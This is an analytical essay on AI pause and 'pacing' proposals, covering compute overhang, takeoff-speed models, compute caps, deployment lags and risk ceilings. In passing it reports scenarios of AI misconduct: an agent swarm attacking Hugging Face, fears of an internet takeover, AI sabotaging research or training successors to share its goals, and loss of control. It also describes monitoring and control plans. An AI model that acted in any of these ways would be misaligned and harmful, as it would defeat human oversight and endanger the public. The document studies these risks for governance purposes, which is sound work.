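Pausing both inputs for two years delays takeoff by two years and leaves their mix unchanged, while pausing only one for that long delays takeoff by just a year, because the other keeps growing.

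Three times as much hardware runs about the same number of AI researchers if less efficient software makes each copy need three times as much computing power. The software improvements that have not yet been made may matter more. In the formula A = R^r, where A is software efficiency and R is cumulative research, setting r at 1.2 means that software about a third as efficient took only 38% as much research to produce. Each further doubling of efficiency then also takes 38% as much research as it would have without the pause. If AI does that research on a fixed stock of chips, a takeoff that would have lasted 12 months lasts less than five.

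On these figures, the software pause adds a year before takeoff and removes about seven months from takeoff. This is a net loss if a month during takeoff is worth twice as much as a month before it. By the same calculation, a pause in hardware alone would lengthen takeoff from 12 months to about two and a half years.

These numbers are rough. With r at 3.6, the software pause would shorten the takeoff only to about nine months, because the difficulty of finding new ideas grows more slowly. The calculation also leaves out the time labs need to train new models, which would reduce the difference, and the extra experiments they could run with more chips, which would increase it.

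### A model in which a pause backfires

*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* (2023) applies the same reasoning to three inputs: the money a lab spends on training, the computing power each dollar buys, and the efficiency of the software. Capability is the sum of their logarithms. Each input can grow only by a fixed amount, and whatever growth remains when takeoff starts is an overhang. Takeoff starts when capability reaches 36 OOMs, and its speed at that moment is:

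Takeoff speed = the sum, over the three overhangs, of (original size × share remaining × rate of use)

The rate of use is the share of the remaining overhang that AI developers use up each year. It is highest for software, because developers can improve software without building anything. The rate for software also rises with the fourth root of the money spent on training. A lab that spends 100 times as much trains its model on about ten times as much data, and the computer needed for this can run ten times as many copies of the finished model. The copies duplicate some of each other's work, so they do only about three times as much research.

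When spending uses up its overhang three times as fast before takeoff, peak takeoff speed rises from 24 to 52 orders of magnitude of effective compute a year. The author calls these numbers "much more illustrative than predictive" and considers the relative increase more important. Even the lower speed would multiply effective compute by a trillion trillion in a year.

The relative increase depends mostly on the fourth-root term, though. Without it, the same change in spending raises the peak only from 25.5 to 28 OOMs a year, or about 10%. The author concedes that the model may greatly overestimate this effect. Several other inputs are also arbitrary, including the assumption that developers use up overhangs about 100 times as fast once takeoff starts.

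In the model, pausing software research and scaling up hardware faster both make takeoff faster, because labs reach the threshold with more hardware and less efficient software. Anyone who uses the model to argue against a pause therefore also has reason to worry about the race to build larger computing clusters. If timelines are long, however, spending reaches its limit before takeoff anyway, so spending more early on leaves takeoff speed unchanged and gives researchers longer to study capable AI.

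The author favors work on software instead, especially scaffolding that makes the first very capable AI expensive to run. Having ten expensive AI researchers in 2029 might be safer than being able to run 10,000 for the first time in 2030. But following this advice would also bring AGI sooner, and the model doesn't count the safety research lost as a result.

Davidson objected in the comments that the model treats the spending overhang as fixed, when it doubles every couple of years as the world spends more on AI chips. The overhang depends on the share of the world's chips that the largest training run uses. If that run stays the same size for four years while the stock of chips quadruples, a lab could scale up four times as far as before. Davidson concluded that the model underestimates the benefit of raising spending quickly, since this gives the overhang less time to grow. The objection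 weakens the model's case against fast scaling and strengthens the case against capping training runs while factories keep making chips.

### Belrose's case against a pause

In the essay *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that governments would probably leave chip development out of any pause because graphics chips have so many other uses. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power that a dollar bought doubled every 2.5 years. At that rate, it would grow 16-fold during a ten-year pause and 256-fold during a 20-year one. If governments then lifted the pause all at once, labs could immediately train much more powerful models.

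Belrose expected a pause to end suddenly, because countries outside the agreement would start to catch up and governments inside it would face pressure to let their own labs resume. Even if they lifted the limits gradually, labs would gain access to computing power faster than if there had never been a pause. She thought almost all the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI came from fast takeoffs. She also expected takeoff to be gradual by default, so in her view a pause would create a danger that might not otherwise exist. A gradual takeoff is less plausible now that AI has sped up research at a leading lab, and if takeoff will be fast anyway, a pause would add less danger.

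In the comments, critics replied that a temporary pause could give governments time to agree on stronger international regulation. Belrose answered that calling a pause a stop-gap doesn't guarantee anything will follow it.

The size of the overhang is also disputable. Data used in the 2025 update of Davidson's model show the effective compute of leading models growing about 12-fold a year. At that pace, the 16-fold gain from ten years of cheaper chips equals little more than one year of progress. But the 16-fold figure excludes better software, larger budgets and growth in the number of chips.

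A commenter on *Against “argument from overhang risk”* reached a far higher figure for a three-year cap on the largest training runs. The commenter estimated that hardware and software would each improve 64-fold and budgets would grow eightfold, so labs could do a training run about 33,000 times as large when the cap ended. The hardware figure is probably much too high, since the trend Belrose cites would give only a 2.3-fold improvement in three years. Using that figure lowers the total to about 1,200-fold, which is still close to the roughly 1,700-fold increase that three years of growth at 12-fold a year would have brought.

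Most of that overhang comes from software, and that part would exist only if researchers kept improving software during the cap. A pause that also stopped their work would leave the gains for AI to find later, which would take at least some time.

### Whether labs could catch up

In *Cruxes for overhang* (AI Impacts, 2023), Zach Stein-Perlman argues that a limit on training runs leads to unusually fast progress later only if the limit ends suddenly or labs find a way around it, and only if labs can then catch up with where they would have been without it.

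Labs are unlikely to catch up fully after a pause, because they learn from each training run how to do the next one. A run of 10^28 FLOP will go better if the lab did a run a tenth as large a year earlier. Progress in AI also brings in revenue, investors and skilled staff, and a pause would interrupt all of these.

*Against “argument from overhang risk”* adds that chipmakers would invest less if their largest customers cut back, and that fewer people would enter the field. Some work also has to be done in order, so using up an overhang might take nearly as long as making the same progress without a pause. Its author expects even a gradual takeoff to last only a couple of years. On that view, people lose valuable time to the overhang only if labs use it up within months.

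Several commenters thought this underestimated demand for chips. Companies would still need them to run existing models, and chipmakers also sell to other industries. One commenter estimated that if governments capped only the largest training runs, about 90% of the overhang problem would remain. This objection is stronger than it was in 2023, because AI companies now earn far more from the models they already have. A broad pause on AI research and use would reduce chip production much more than a cap on training runs, but it would be harder for governments to impose.

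Chip production during a pause also makes the pause more likely to end suddenly. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models two countries that agree to stop improving AI while their computing power keeps doubling every six months. One of them starts six months behind. If it secretly broke the agreement at the start, it would need 12 months to catch up with the leader's frozen AI. If it broke the agreement after two years, it would have 16 times as much computing power and would need less than six months.

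The other country would therefore have less time to respond, and both would have to spend more on monitoring. In Gan's main example, the agreement stops being worth its cost after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to almost 32 months. The inputs are illustrative, but agreements that let chips accumulate generally become harder to keep as breaking them becomes more dangerous.

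### Overhangs in other technologies

If pauses usually led to rapid catch-up, there should be examples from other technologies. For AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger looked for them in several hundred graphs of technological progress. In each example, something outside the technology, such as a war or a ban, had to interrupt a clear trend while an important input kept improving. Progress then had to be unusually fast after the interruption ended.

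Only the land speed record came close. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work. Engineers then developed jet engines for aircraft, but private buyers couldn't easily get one until after 1958. A jet-powered car first broke the record in 1963, and speeds rose very quickly for two years. They didn't quite return to the earlier trend, though, and another long pause followed. Few people spent much money on the record, so developers of a more valuable technology might have adopted an advance like the jet engine sooner.

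Other cases look similar on a graph but have different causes. The capacity of optical cables stalled because one new generation of cables needed three technical changes at once, and then it caught up with its trend. Progress in particle accelerators also slowed at times until physicists found better designs. These examples are more like AGI arriving late because an idea was missing than like a deliberate pause.

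Prohibition, the US ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933, was a real ban that ended completely. General manufacturing improved during the ban, so alcohol might have become much cheaper soon after it ended. Heninger found no good data on costs, but Americans drank less after the ban than before it, which doesn't suggest a sudden fall in price. Commenters on the article considered the US Navy between the world wars as another possible case, but a navy's size depends mostly on the international situation, and other great powers' navies didn't follow the same pattern.

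People think about overhang differently in other fields, such as nuclear power. Supporters of nuclear power hope that lighter regulation could make new reactors about ten times cheaper, returning costs to their 1960s level. None of them expects reactors to become a million times cheaper, as they would if costs suddenly fell to where the early 1960s trend would have taken them by now.

Bans also seldom end completely. Scientists paused experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974, then replaced the ban with strict guidelines the next year. Heninger adds that even a temporary ban drives investors and talented people elsewhere, and that AI is such a large customer for chipmakers that a ban would affect them too. By contrast, carmakers chasing speed records bought almost none of the world's jet engines.

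One reader replied to AI Impacts that most technologies are limited by research into them, whereas the main bottleneck in AI may be compute, which keeps getting cheaper. This is a good reason not to rely too much on the historical record, because very few of the cases involve a ban that ended suddenly while the technology's main input kept improving. They are better evidence about how bans usually end than about what would happen if an AI pause ended that way. Heninger concludes that overhang is plausible but shouldn't be the default expectation. This seems right for a broad pause, but less convincing for a narrow cap on training runs that leaves companies free to buy chips and improve software.

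### Safety work during the delay

A faster takeoff could still be safer if researchers used the delay well. Belrose doubted that they would, because they could test their ideas only on models no more capable than GPT-4. She thought safety research had been poor before GPT-3, when researchers had no general AI to study and relied on theory. A pause starting now would give them much better models to study, since current models already do a large part of the work at a leading lab.

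In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) calculates how a pause affects risk when computing power keeps growing. In the main scenario, which uses the AI Futures Project's judgements, a lab at full speed needs 18 months to get from an Automated Coder to Top-Expert-Dominating AI, with a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of AI along the way. Computing power doubles every six months, and quadrupling it doubles the speed of research.

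Suppose a lab pauses for 12 months as soon as it has an Automated Coder, and has four times as much computing power when it resumes. Gan's equations imply that it then needs only about 11 months to reach Top-Expert-Dominating AI, instead of 18, so the pause delays that milestone by only about five months. The second half of the rise in capability, which carries most of the risk, takes 2.1 months instead of 2.9.

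Yet in the model, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 70%, even if safety researchers learn nothing during the pause. Some of the risk builds up for as long as a dangerous AI exists, so a lab that passes through the dangerous stages faster faces less of it. The rest comes from each advance in capability, no matter how quickly the advance happens.

People who worry about overhang reject that last assumption. If people have less time to test each system and fix its faults, the same advances are probably more dangerous when they come faster. Gan acknowledges that a pause could increase risk in that case. So the result shows that a shorter takeoff isn't always more dangerous, but not how dangerous speed itself is.

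Safety research could matter more than either effect. In the scenario, a year of safety research at the usual level removes about 64% of all later risk. But Gan chose that figure to match a judgement by the AI Futures Project, and nobody has measured how much safety research reduces risk.

Labs also don't have to use their extra chips to go faster. After a year's wait, a lab could follow the original 18-month path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use much of the rest for safety. This would require governments to keep some limits in place after the pause, or labs to hold back voluntarily.

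The best time for a pause depends on the same trade-offs. If researchers learn nothing, a 12-month pause raises the risk when it starts more than about 13 months into takeoff, because the lab keeps a more dangerous AI running while it waits. If they learn much more from advanced systems, a late pause could be better. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which considers only the interests of people alive today, Bostrom finds that the best plan is often to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before fully deploying it. A pause at that point lengthens takeoff directly, regardless of its effect on the overhang. But he warns that badly implemented pauses could do more harm than good.

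### Limits on training runs, research, chips and spending

Measures that delay AGI by the same amount can have opposite effects on takeoff speed. The table assumes that governments apply only one limit and lift it shortly before takeoff would begin.

| What governments limit | What keeps growing | Likely effect on takeoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Size of training runs | Chip supply and software | Faster, especially if the limit ends suddenly |
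| AI research | Chip supply | Faster |
| Chip production | Software, at a slower pace | Slower |
| Spending on chips | Software, at a slower pace, and unspent money | Slower at first |
| All of these together | Very little | About the same |

A fixed cap on training runs carries the greatest risk of a sudden jump, because labs can prepare for the day it ends. Stein-Perlman suggests raising the cap gradually or replacing it with safety tests for large training runs. Either would let labs use their accumulated chips in stages.

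A limit on research stops those preparations, but it leaves easy software gains for AI to find once research resumes. The effect would be smaller if chipmakers also cut production. Stein-Perlman thinks slowing the spread of ideas between labs clearly creates no overhang.

Limits on chips are more likely to slow takeoff. Software progress would slow too, because researchers need compute for experiments. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) finds that if compute grew half as fast, METR's time horizon would also grow half as fast. This finding assumes no software intelligence explosion, so it applies only to the period before one. In the example with hardware and software, halving hardware growth alone moves the start of takeoff from year 3 to year 4. Halving software growth as well moves it to year 6.

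The AI Futures Project's model, which *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) introduces, also covers takeoff. One of its developers used it to see what would happen if the compute for training and experiments stopped growing:

| Compute stops growing | Automated Coder arrives | Time from then to superintelligence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 2030 | 1.3 years |
| Start of 2029 | March 2031 | About 4 years |
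| Start of 2027 | 2039 | More than 5 years |

The dates are from before Kokotajlo moved his forecasts earlier, but the comparison is still useful. The 2029 freeze delays the Automated Coder by only about a year and makes takeoff three times as long. A chip limit that starts shortly before takeoff could therefore give people much more time during takeoff, when it is most valuable, without a long delay before it. In both cases the freeze lasts throughout takeoff, so neither shows what would happen if governments lifted it halfway through.

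If governments lifted a limit on chip production, labs couldn't catch up immediately, because new factories take years to build. This makes chip limits less likely to cause a sudden jump than limits on training runs. The main danger is that researchers would keep improving software while the limit was in place, which would make each chip more useful and let any group that evaded the limit do more with a few chips.

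The effect of limiting spending depends on whether chipmakers lose revenue. If governments stop a lab from renting more chips for its largest training run but other companies still buy them, the overhang grows, as Davidson's objection implies. If less money reaches chipmakers, they build fewer factories, and less hardware is available when takeoff starts. A tax on all compute would have this second effect, and Stein-Perlman likewise thinks that raising the cost of compute creates no overhang. Investors might still have a lot of unspent money, but it would add few new chips in a takeoff lasting months.

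## What the 2026 proposals to slow AI do to arrival date and takeoff length

When people called for a pause in 2023, AI was doing very little AI research, so a pause would mainly have postponed the start of takeoff. Most of the 2026 proposals focus on the period when AI automates that research. They would slow AI progress during takeoff or shortly before it, when extra time is probably most valuable.

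### From a later start to a longer takeoff

In late July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called Pacing the Frontier. They warned that AI might soon improve too fast for people to understand or control it, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Pacing means limiting how fast the most advanced AI improves. According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026), the signatories included Pachocki of OpenAI and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and both companies endorsed the letter. By an early count, about 10% of Anthropic's staff and about 3% of OpenAI's had signed. The signatories asked only for preparation, so the letter by itself doesn't change when takeoff starts or how long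 it lasts.

Earlier that month, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) had published *AI 2040*, a much more ambitious plan. In their scenario, which is a recommendation and not a prediction, the US and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to *Executive summary*, an outside summary of the plan, countries first declare their computing power and pause all new training runs, then resume training after long negotiations. All AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders.

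If the governments reach a deal before AI can do all of a lab's coding, part of the ten-year delay comes before takeoff. If they reach it afterwards, the whole delay lengthens takeoff.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called in September for AI to be slowed down. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and he worried that a similar swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He thinks slowing AI made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones, but that an extra year or two now, before AI reaches critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk.

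His second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlines legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and a limit on how quickly labs can use new models to build better ones. He still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable.

### Pauses and minimum shares of compute

Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knows what pacing would mean in practice. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August, gives a detailed answer, describing four measures that the US government could impose on domestic companies.

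The simplest proposal is a temporary pause, during which labs must use all their chips to serve customers. A pause before the Automated Coder arrives postpones the start of takeoff, while a later one lengthens takeoff. Either way, the final delay can be shorter than the pause, as in Gan's scenario, because labs resume with more computing power. The AI Futures Project adds that labs could generate training data in advance, and that people could keep making existing models cheaper to run. It treats a pause as a stopgap until governments can set up something better.

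The second measure sets minimum shares of compute, for example 70% for customers and 25% for safety research, which leaves at most 5% for making AI more capable. Labs would have to publish the results of the safety research and nearly all of its code, so a lab that used this compute to make its AI more capable would be paying for research its rivals could copy. Without this rule, auditors would have to decide which projects are really about safety, and many projects mix safety and capabilities work.

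Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a similar rule that caps research on capabilities at 15% of a lab's compute. They roughly estimate that starting the cap in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. They don't expect this delay to be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the year to set up a more lasting arrangement such as the one in *AI 2040*.

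The AI Futures Project expects that if governments impose minimum shares early, this will delay the Automated Coder more than it lengthens takeoff. Even if the minimum shares start only when the Automated Coder arrives, most of the extra time comes while AI is still relatively weak.

In the equations of Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, limiting the compute a lab spends on capability research mainly lengthens the first half of the rise in capability. At full speed, the lab spends half its compute on this research, and takeoff lasts 18 months, 15 of them in the first half of the rise. If the lab may spend only 7.7%, takeoff lasts 30 months, and about 11 of the extra 12 months fall in the first half. The second half lengthens only from 2.9 months to 3.8.

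One reason is that progress starts slowly, so slowing everything by the same factor adds the most months at the start. Another is that the lab keeps getting more chips, so by the time AI is halfway through the rise, 7.7% of its compute is about three times as much as 50% was at the start of takeoff.

The AI Futures Project considers this a serious drawback, because later systems are more dangerous and could also help more with safety research. But it acknowledges that more time at low capability could be useful if labs' security is poor, because the models rivals could steal would be less advanced.

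Reserving a minimum share of compute for safety research doesn't have to slow takeoff. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Gan finds that AI reaches each level of capability on the same date if labs take the extra compute from customers, and later if they take it from capability research. In the main scenario, taking it from customers cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. For the same loss to customers, the best rule Gan tested that also slows capability research lowers the risk by less than one further percentage point. Most of the benefit in this model comes from doing more safety research early, and slowing takeoff adds little.

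How much a cap slows progress depends on how much of that progress comes from compute. METR attributed about 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a lab whose researchers became more productive would also give them more compute for experiments, and that accounting for this cuts AI's share to below 50%. In his equation, cutting research compute to a quarter would slow software progress by almost half, even if researchers and their AI assistants did the same amount of work. This makes a cap more attractive, but his estimate assumes that Anthropic used its compute as it had reason to.

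### Using only older models for AI research

The third measure would let labs use AI for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. Labs could still train and sell better models, but they couldn't immediately use them to build the next ones.

When AI improves slowly, a nine-month-old model is nearly as good as a new one, so the rule barely holds a lab back. If AI improves ten times as fast, the same model is as far behind as a seven-and-a-half-year-old model would be at the slower pace. The rule also gives the feedback loop a minimum generation time, in Ord's sense, because each model has to wait nine months before it can help with research. That would greatly slow a loop whose rounds take weeks but hardly change one whose rounds already take years.

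In Gan's equations, a nine-month rule adds seven to eight months to a takeoff that would otherwise have lasted 6, 18 or 36 months. That more than doubles the shortest takeoff but lengthens the longest by only about a fifth. These figures assume that AI's improvement during takeoff makes research ten times as fast in every case. If takeoff is short because AI speeds up research by more than that, the rule should add more time.

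The rule also puts more of its delay in the period when AI is most capable. The table compares three versions of Gan's 18-month takeoff. The two rules each delay Top-Expert-Dominating AI by about a year.

| Rule during takeoff | First half of the rise in capability | Second half |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 15.1 months | 2.9 months |
| Capability research gets 7.7% of compute | 26.2 months | 3.8 months |
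| AI research uses models 21 months old | 22.5 months | About 7.5 months |

A lag also postpones the point at which AI could sabotage research or train its successor to share its goals. The public would usually get to use a model before it helped with AI research, which would give people more warning. But auditors would have to decide which uses of AI count as AI research, which is harder than counting chips.

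In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), Lifland and Romeo Dean judge caps about as good as lags or slightly better, and would ideally use both. The cap would slow progress immediately, and the lag would matter more later. Using both seems sensible, since a lab limited to older models could otherwise make up for some of the loss by running more of them.

### Anthropic's six weeks

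Amodei's November essay suggests a milder version of the lag, a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before labs can use a much better model to improve future ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. It has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimates of what these steps would do. The figures are medians with wide uncertainty.

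| Measure | Delay to Superhuman AI Researcher | Delay to Top-Expert-Dominating AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14-day wait throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The longer wait therefore postpones full automation of AI research by about two months and lengthens the next stage by roughly one and a half to three months. Lifland supports the idea but wants a much longer wait.

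The six-week delay is estimated to push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days. The effect is small because Anthropic is postponing one training run while the rest of its research continues. Its researchers can keep testing ideas and improving existing models, and the run will benefit from whatever they have learned when it starts in January. The company mainly loses the help that the new model would have given its researchers during those six weeks.

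A rough calculation gives a similar result. If the new model would make research 6% faster than the current one, going without it for 42 days delays progress by about two and a half days. The 14-day wait causes a longer delay because it applies to every new model, including later ones that would speed up research much more. Lifland thinks the estimate of 2 to 3 days is slightly too low. The estimate covers only the delay in capabilities, and six weeks of work on security could be useful even if dangerous AI arrives on almost the same date.

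### Ceilings on risk

The AI Futures Project's fourth measure would limit risk directly. Independent assessors would estimate the danger from each lab's future work, and the government might require every lab to stay below a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. This limit is far laxer than the standards in other industries. US aviation rules, for example, allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

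Since early takeoff is less dangerous, a ceiling mostly lengthens the later stages. It would have little effect on when the Automated Coder arrives unless AI became very risky before then. In Gan's scenario, three labs running at full speed stay under a combined ceiling of about 5% a month for the first 13 months. They then have to slow down, so the year that the ceiling adds falls entirely in the last two-thirds of the rise in capability. A ceiling also gives labs a reason to choose a safer design, even if it is less efficient.

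The disadvantage of a risk ceiling is that nobody can predict how long the delay will be. Fixed compute shares determine the dates but leave the risk uncertain. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan asks whether a government could promise both a limit on risk and a maximum delay of 12 months, roughly the time a rival would need to catch up.

Without any safety research, the final AI in the scenario is about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so researchers must halve the danger almost six times. If a lab uses all its compute for safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, and the work takes at least 17.2 months. The lab has 30 months, counting the 18-month takeoff and the 12 months of permitted delay. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, the work can't be finished in that time, and no rule can keep both the danger under the ceiling and the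 delay within 12 months.

That is a minimum, because the lab also needs compute to develop the AI. Gan therefore tests a policy that puts all of a lab's compute into safety research for a year. The lab then follows its original path a year late, using one-eighth of its compute for capability research and the rest for safety. This policy fulfils both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At 69%, the risk of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% in the full-speed scenario, but customers would get no service for 30 months. If safety research is as productive as assumed, the policy of this kind with the smallest loss to customers needs only seven and a half months of safety research first. Customers then lose about 4% of what the service would be worth to them over five years.

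Gan set the productivity of safety research using the AI Futures Project's judgement that a good system of risk assessment could cut the risk from 75% to 40%, so the 8% is only as reliable as that judgement. The trade-off is the more useful result, because a government that doesn't know how productive safety research is can't guarantee both low risk and a short delay.

The AI Futures Project also worries that labs would pressure the assessors, and that a government could use the assessors' judgements to punish a company it disliked. For now, it prefers limits on compute, which are easier to check. Nearly every measure would still need auditors to verify how labs use their chips. Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a lab could otherwise do the forbidden research on unmonitored chips.

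### What happens to the extra chips

None of the AI Futures Project's four measures limits chip production. They mostly change what labs do with their chips, so hardware can keep accumulating.

| Measure | Use of chips while it applies | If the government suddenly lifts it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Temporary pause | All serve customers | Labs can move them to research |
| Minimum shares | Most serve customers | Labs can greatly increase research compute |
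| Nine-month rule | Labs decide | Little spare hardware, but better AI can start research immediately |
| Risk ceiling | Labs decide, within the limit on risk | Labs can move chips from safety to capability research |

If a government lifted a 5% limit on the share of compute a lab can spend on research, and the lab went back to spending half, its research compute would immediately rise tenfold. In Gan's equations, that would make research about three times as fast.

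The AI Futures Project worries more about overhang in international agreements, which could last for years or decades before collapsing. Its plan, *AI 2040*, therefore includes "mutually assured compute destruction", which would let each side destroy the other's computing power. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, a critique of the plan, reports that the AI Futures Project estimates about a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. At those odds, the plan depends heavily on the threat to destroy chips being credible.

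Amodei's proposals don't limit the growth of American computing power either. He supports export controls, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists three bills Amodei backs, including one on chip security. These would slow the growth of China's computing power, but American labs could still accumulate chips.

### Competitors and lost benefits

The most common objection to pacing in the US is that China would catch up. In August, the AI Futures Project put the American lead at four to eight months, but estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if American labs stopped. Chinese companies learn a lot from American models and algorithms, so they would slow down too if American labs did. Pacing in the US alone could therefore gain about a year, and only an international agreement could gain much more.

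In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that the US lead over China in computing power matters more than its lead in time. The US has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that this makes the American lab's research about 1.9 times as fast when the two labs' AI is equally capable. The American lab could then match the Chinese lab's pace with less than a third of its own research compute. Parrack adds that careful work may cause little delay overall, since accidents have already set OpenAI back by weeks or months.

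The argument supports moderate limits better than strict ones. In Larsen and Dean's example, a lab uses 64% of its compute for capability research. If an American and a Chinese lab both started at that share, capping the American lab at 15% would make its research slightly slower than the Chinese lab's, and capping it at 5% would make it only about half as fast. A US government that wanted to keep its lead could tighten the rules only briefly unless it also strengthened controls on chips.

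A single company faces the same problem with its domestic rivals. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, suggests that one leading lab could stop its capability research, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if nobody followed. The lab's losses would be limited, but the pause would cause only a limited delay if the others carried on.

Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, accepts that the labs may be sincere but argues that pacing would also help them strategically. That strategic benefit is a good reason to have outsiders set and check the rules, but it hardly affects how much a slower takeoff would reduce the risk.

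Critics also disagree about whether the proposals are large enough. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks making them that small would take many years of slower progress, far more than the American lead allows. He wants labs to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate. If Lifland is right, adding a few months to takeoff is useful mainly because it gives governments time to reach an agreement.

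Delay also postpones any benefits of AI, such as the cures for disease that Amodei expects. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, wolajacy (2026) fears that a pause could forfeit these benefits permanently. On this view, today's progress depends on an investment boom that a pause would probably end, making AI development very hard to restart. wolajacy considers never building superintelligence worse than accepting a moderate risk of extinction.

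In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), Katja Grace replies that people are unlikely to give up something so valuable forever, and that regulating too little would be far worse than regulating too much. Most of the proposals also let labs keep serving customers, so they are less likely than a complete shutdown to end the investment boom. A pause that did end the boom would reduce chip production, so it is hard to argue that it would also build up a huge hardware overhang.

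## What each of the four combinations implies for strategy

Altman used the four combinations of early or late AGI and fast or gradual takeoff to ask which future is safest. They can also help people decide what to work on, since a project can fail by finishing too late or by being designed for conditions that no longer hold. Here, "early" means that AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2030, "late" means that this happens afterward, and takeoff is the period from full automation to superintelligence. The dates below are invented examples.

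| | AI research fully automated | Takeoff lasts | Superintelligence arrives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early and fast | End of 2028 | 6 months | Mid-2029 |
| Early and gradual | End of 2028 | 4 years | End of 2032 |
| Late and gradual | End of 2040 | 4 years | End of 2044 |
| Late and sudden | End of 2040 | 6 months | Mid-2041 |

If takeoff is early and fast, a five-year project that starts at the end of 2026 finishes two and a half years after superintelligence. If it is early and gradual, the project finishes during takeoff. If AI arrives late, the project finishes nine years before takeoff begins.

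*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, a January 2026 Forethought research note by Mia Taylor and MacAskill, mainly covers two of these combinations. Its scenarios, in which AI research is automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, range from an early, fast takeoff to a late, gradual one.

### Early and fast

In the 2027 scenario, one of today's leading American labs very probably develops transformative AI first. Rapid software progress could give that lab or its government a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead big enough to overpower everyone else. No binding international agreement on AI exists by then. Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, bets that if AI transforms the world by 2028, it will be because a lab recklessly started a loop of AI self-improvement, as in *AI 2027*.

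Nearly all the useful warning comes before takeoff, from evidence such as METR's measurements at Anthropic, because there is hardly time to pass a law once takeoff starts.

There may also be too little time to use AI to make later AI safe, which every major AI company plans to do. In a conversation with 80,000 Hours recorded in October 2025, Cotra said this plan needs a period of at least six months to a year in which AI is very useful for safety research but not yet uncontrollable. If takeoff lasted days or weeks, people probably wouldn't notice it in time. If it lasted six months, the plan might just work. But a lab or funder that spent three months deciding what to do would use up half of a six-month takeoff, compared with a sixteenth of a four-year one.

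The most valuable work is therefore whatever people can use immediately. A ready-made safety plan might cover how to keep models' written reasoning readable, use other models to watch for sabotage, restrict what an untrusted model can do, and protect models from theft. It also needs to specify how much AI labor will go to safety. Cotra thinks the most likely reason for the plan to fail is that competition stops companies from moving enough AI labor to safety. A company with AI equivalent to 100,000 very capable people might assign the equivalent of only 100 to safety.

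Work inside today's leading labs also matters most here. *AGI Timelines in Governance* (simeon_c, 2022) gave an 85% chance that any AGI built before 2030 would come from an organization already trying to build it in 2022, and recommended concentrating on how those companies govern themselves. It also leaned towards not publicizing the risk, in case governments joined the race, but only while they knew little about AGI. That condition no longer holds, now that lab employees and chief executives publicly ask the US government to act.

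Student outreach, new research fields and support for candidates for state office who might later reach national office all produce results too late. Taylor and MacAskill expect the AI safety community to be rich from its investments in AI companies, but unable to spend most of that money effectively before AI research is automated.

### Early and gradual

The same labs would probably lead at the start of an early, gradual takeoff, but their lead would matter less. The AI Futures Project estimates that the US is four to eight months ahead of China. With that lead, an American lab could get through a six-month takeoff before its nearest Chinese rival has automated research. If takeoff takes four years, several labs in both countries will probably have similar AI for most of it. Agreements between rivals would then matter more, and persuading a single lab to be careful would achieve less.

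If timelines are short and takeoff is slow, people would get little warning before takeoff but a great deal during it. Governments could respond to accidents with new laws and see whether they worked. Companies and governments would also do much of the ordinary safety research, because faulty AI would cost them money. People who already worry about AI could look for problems that others are likely to neglect, whereas in a fast takeoff they might have to do most of the safety research themselves. However, companies mostly fix the faults that customers notice, so the best-hidden faults might remain after years of experience.

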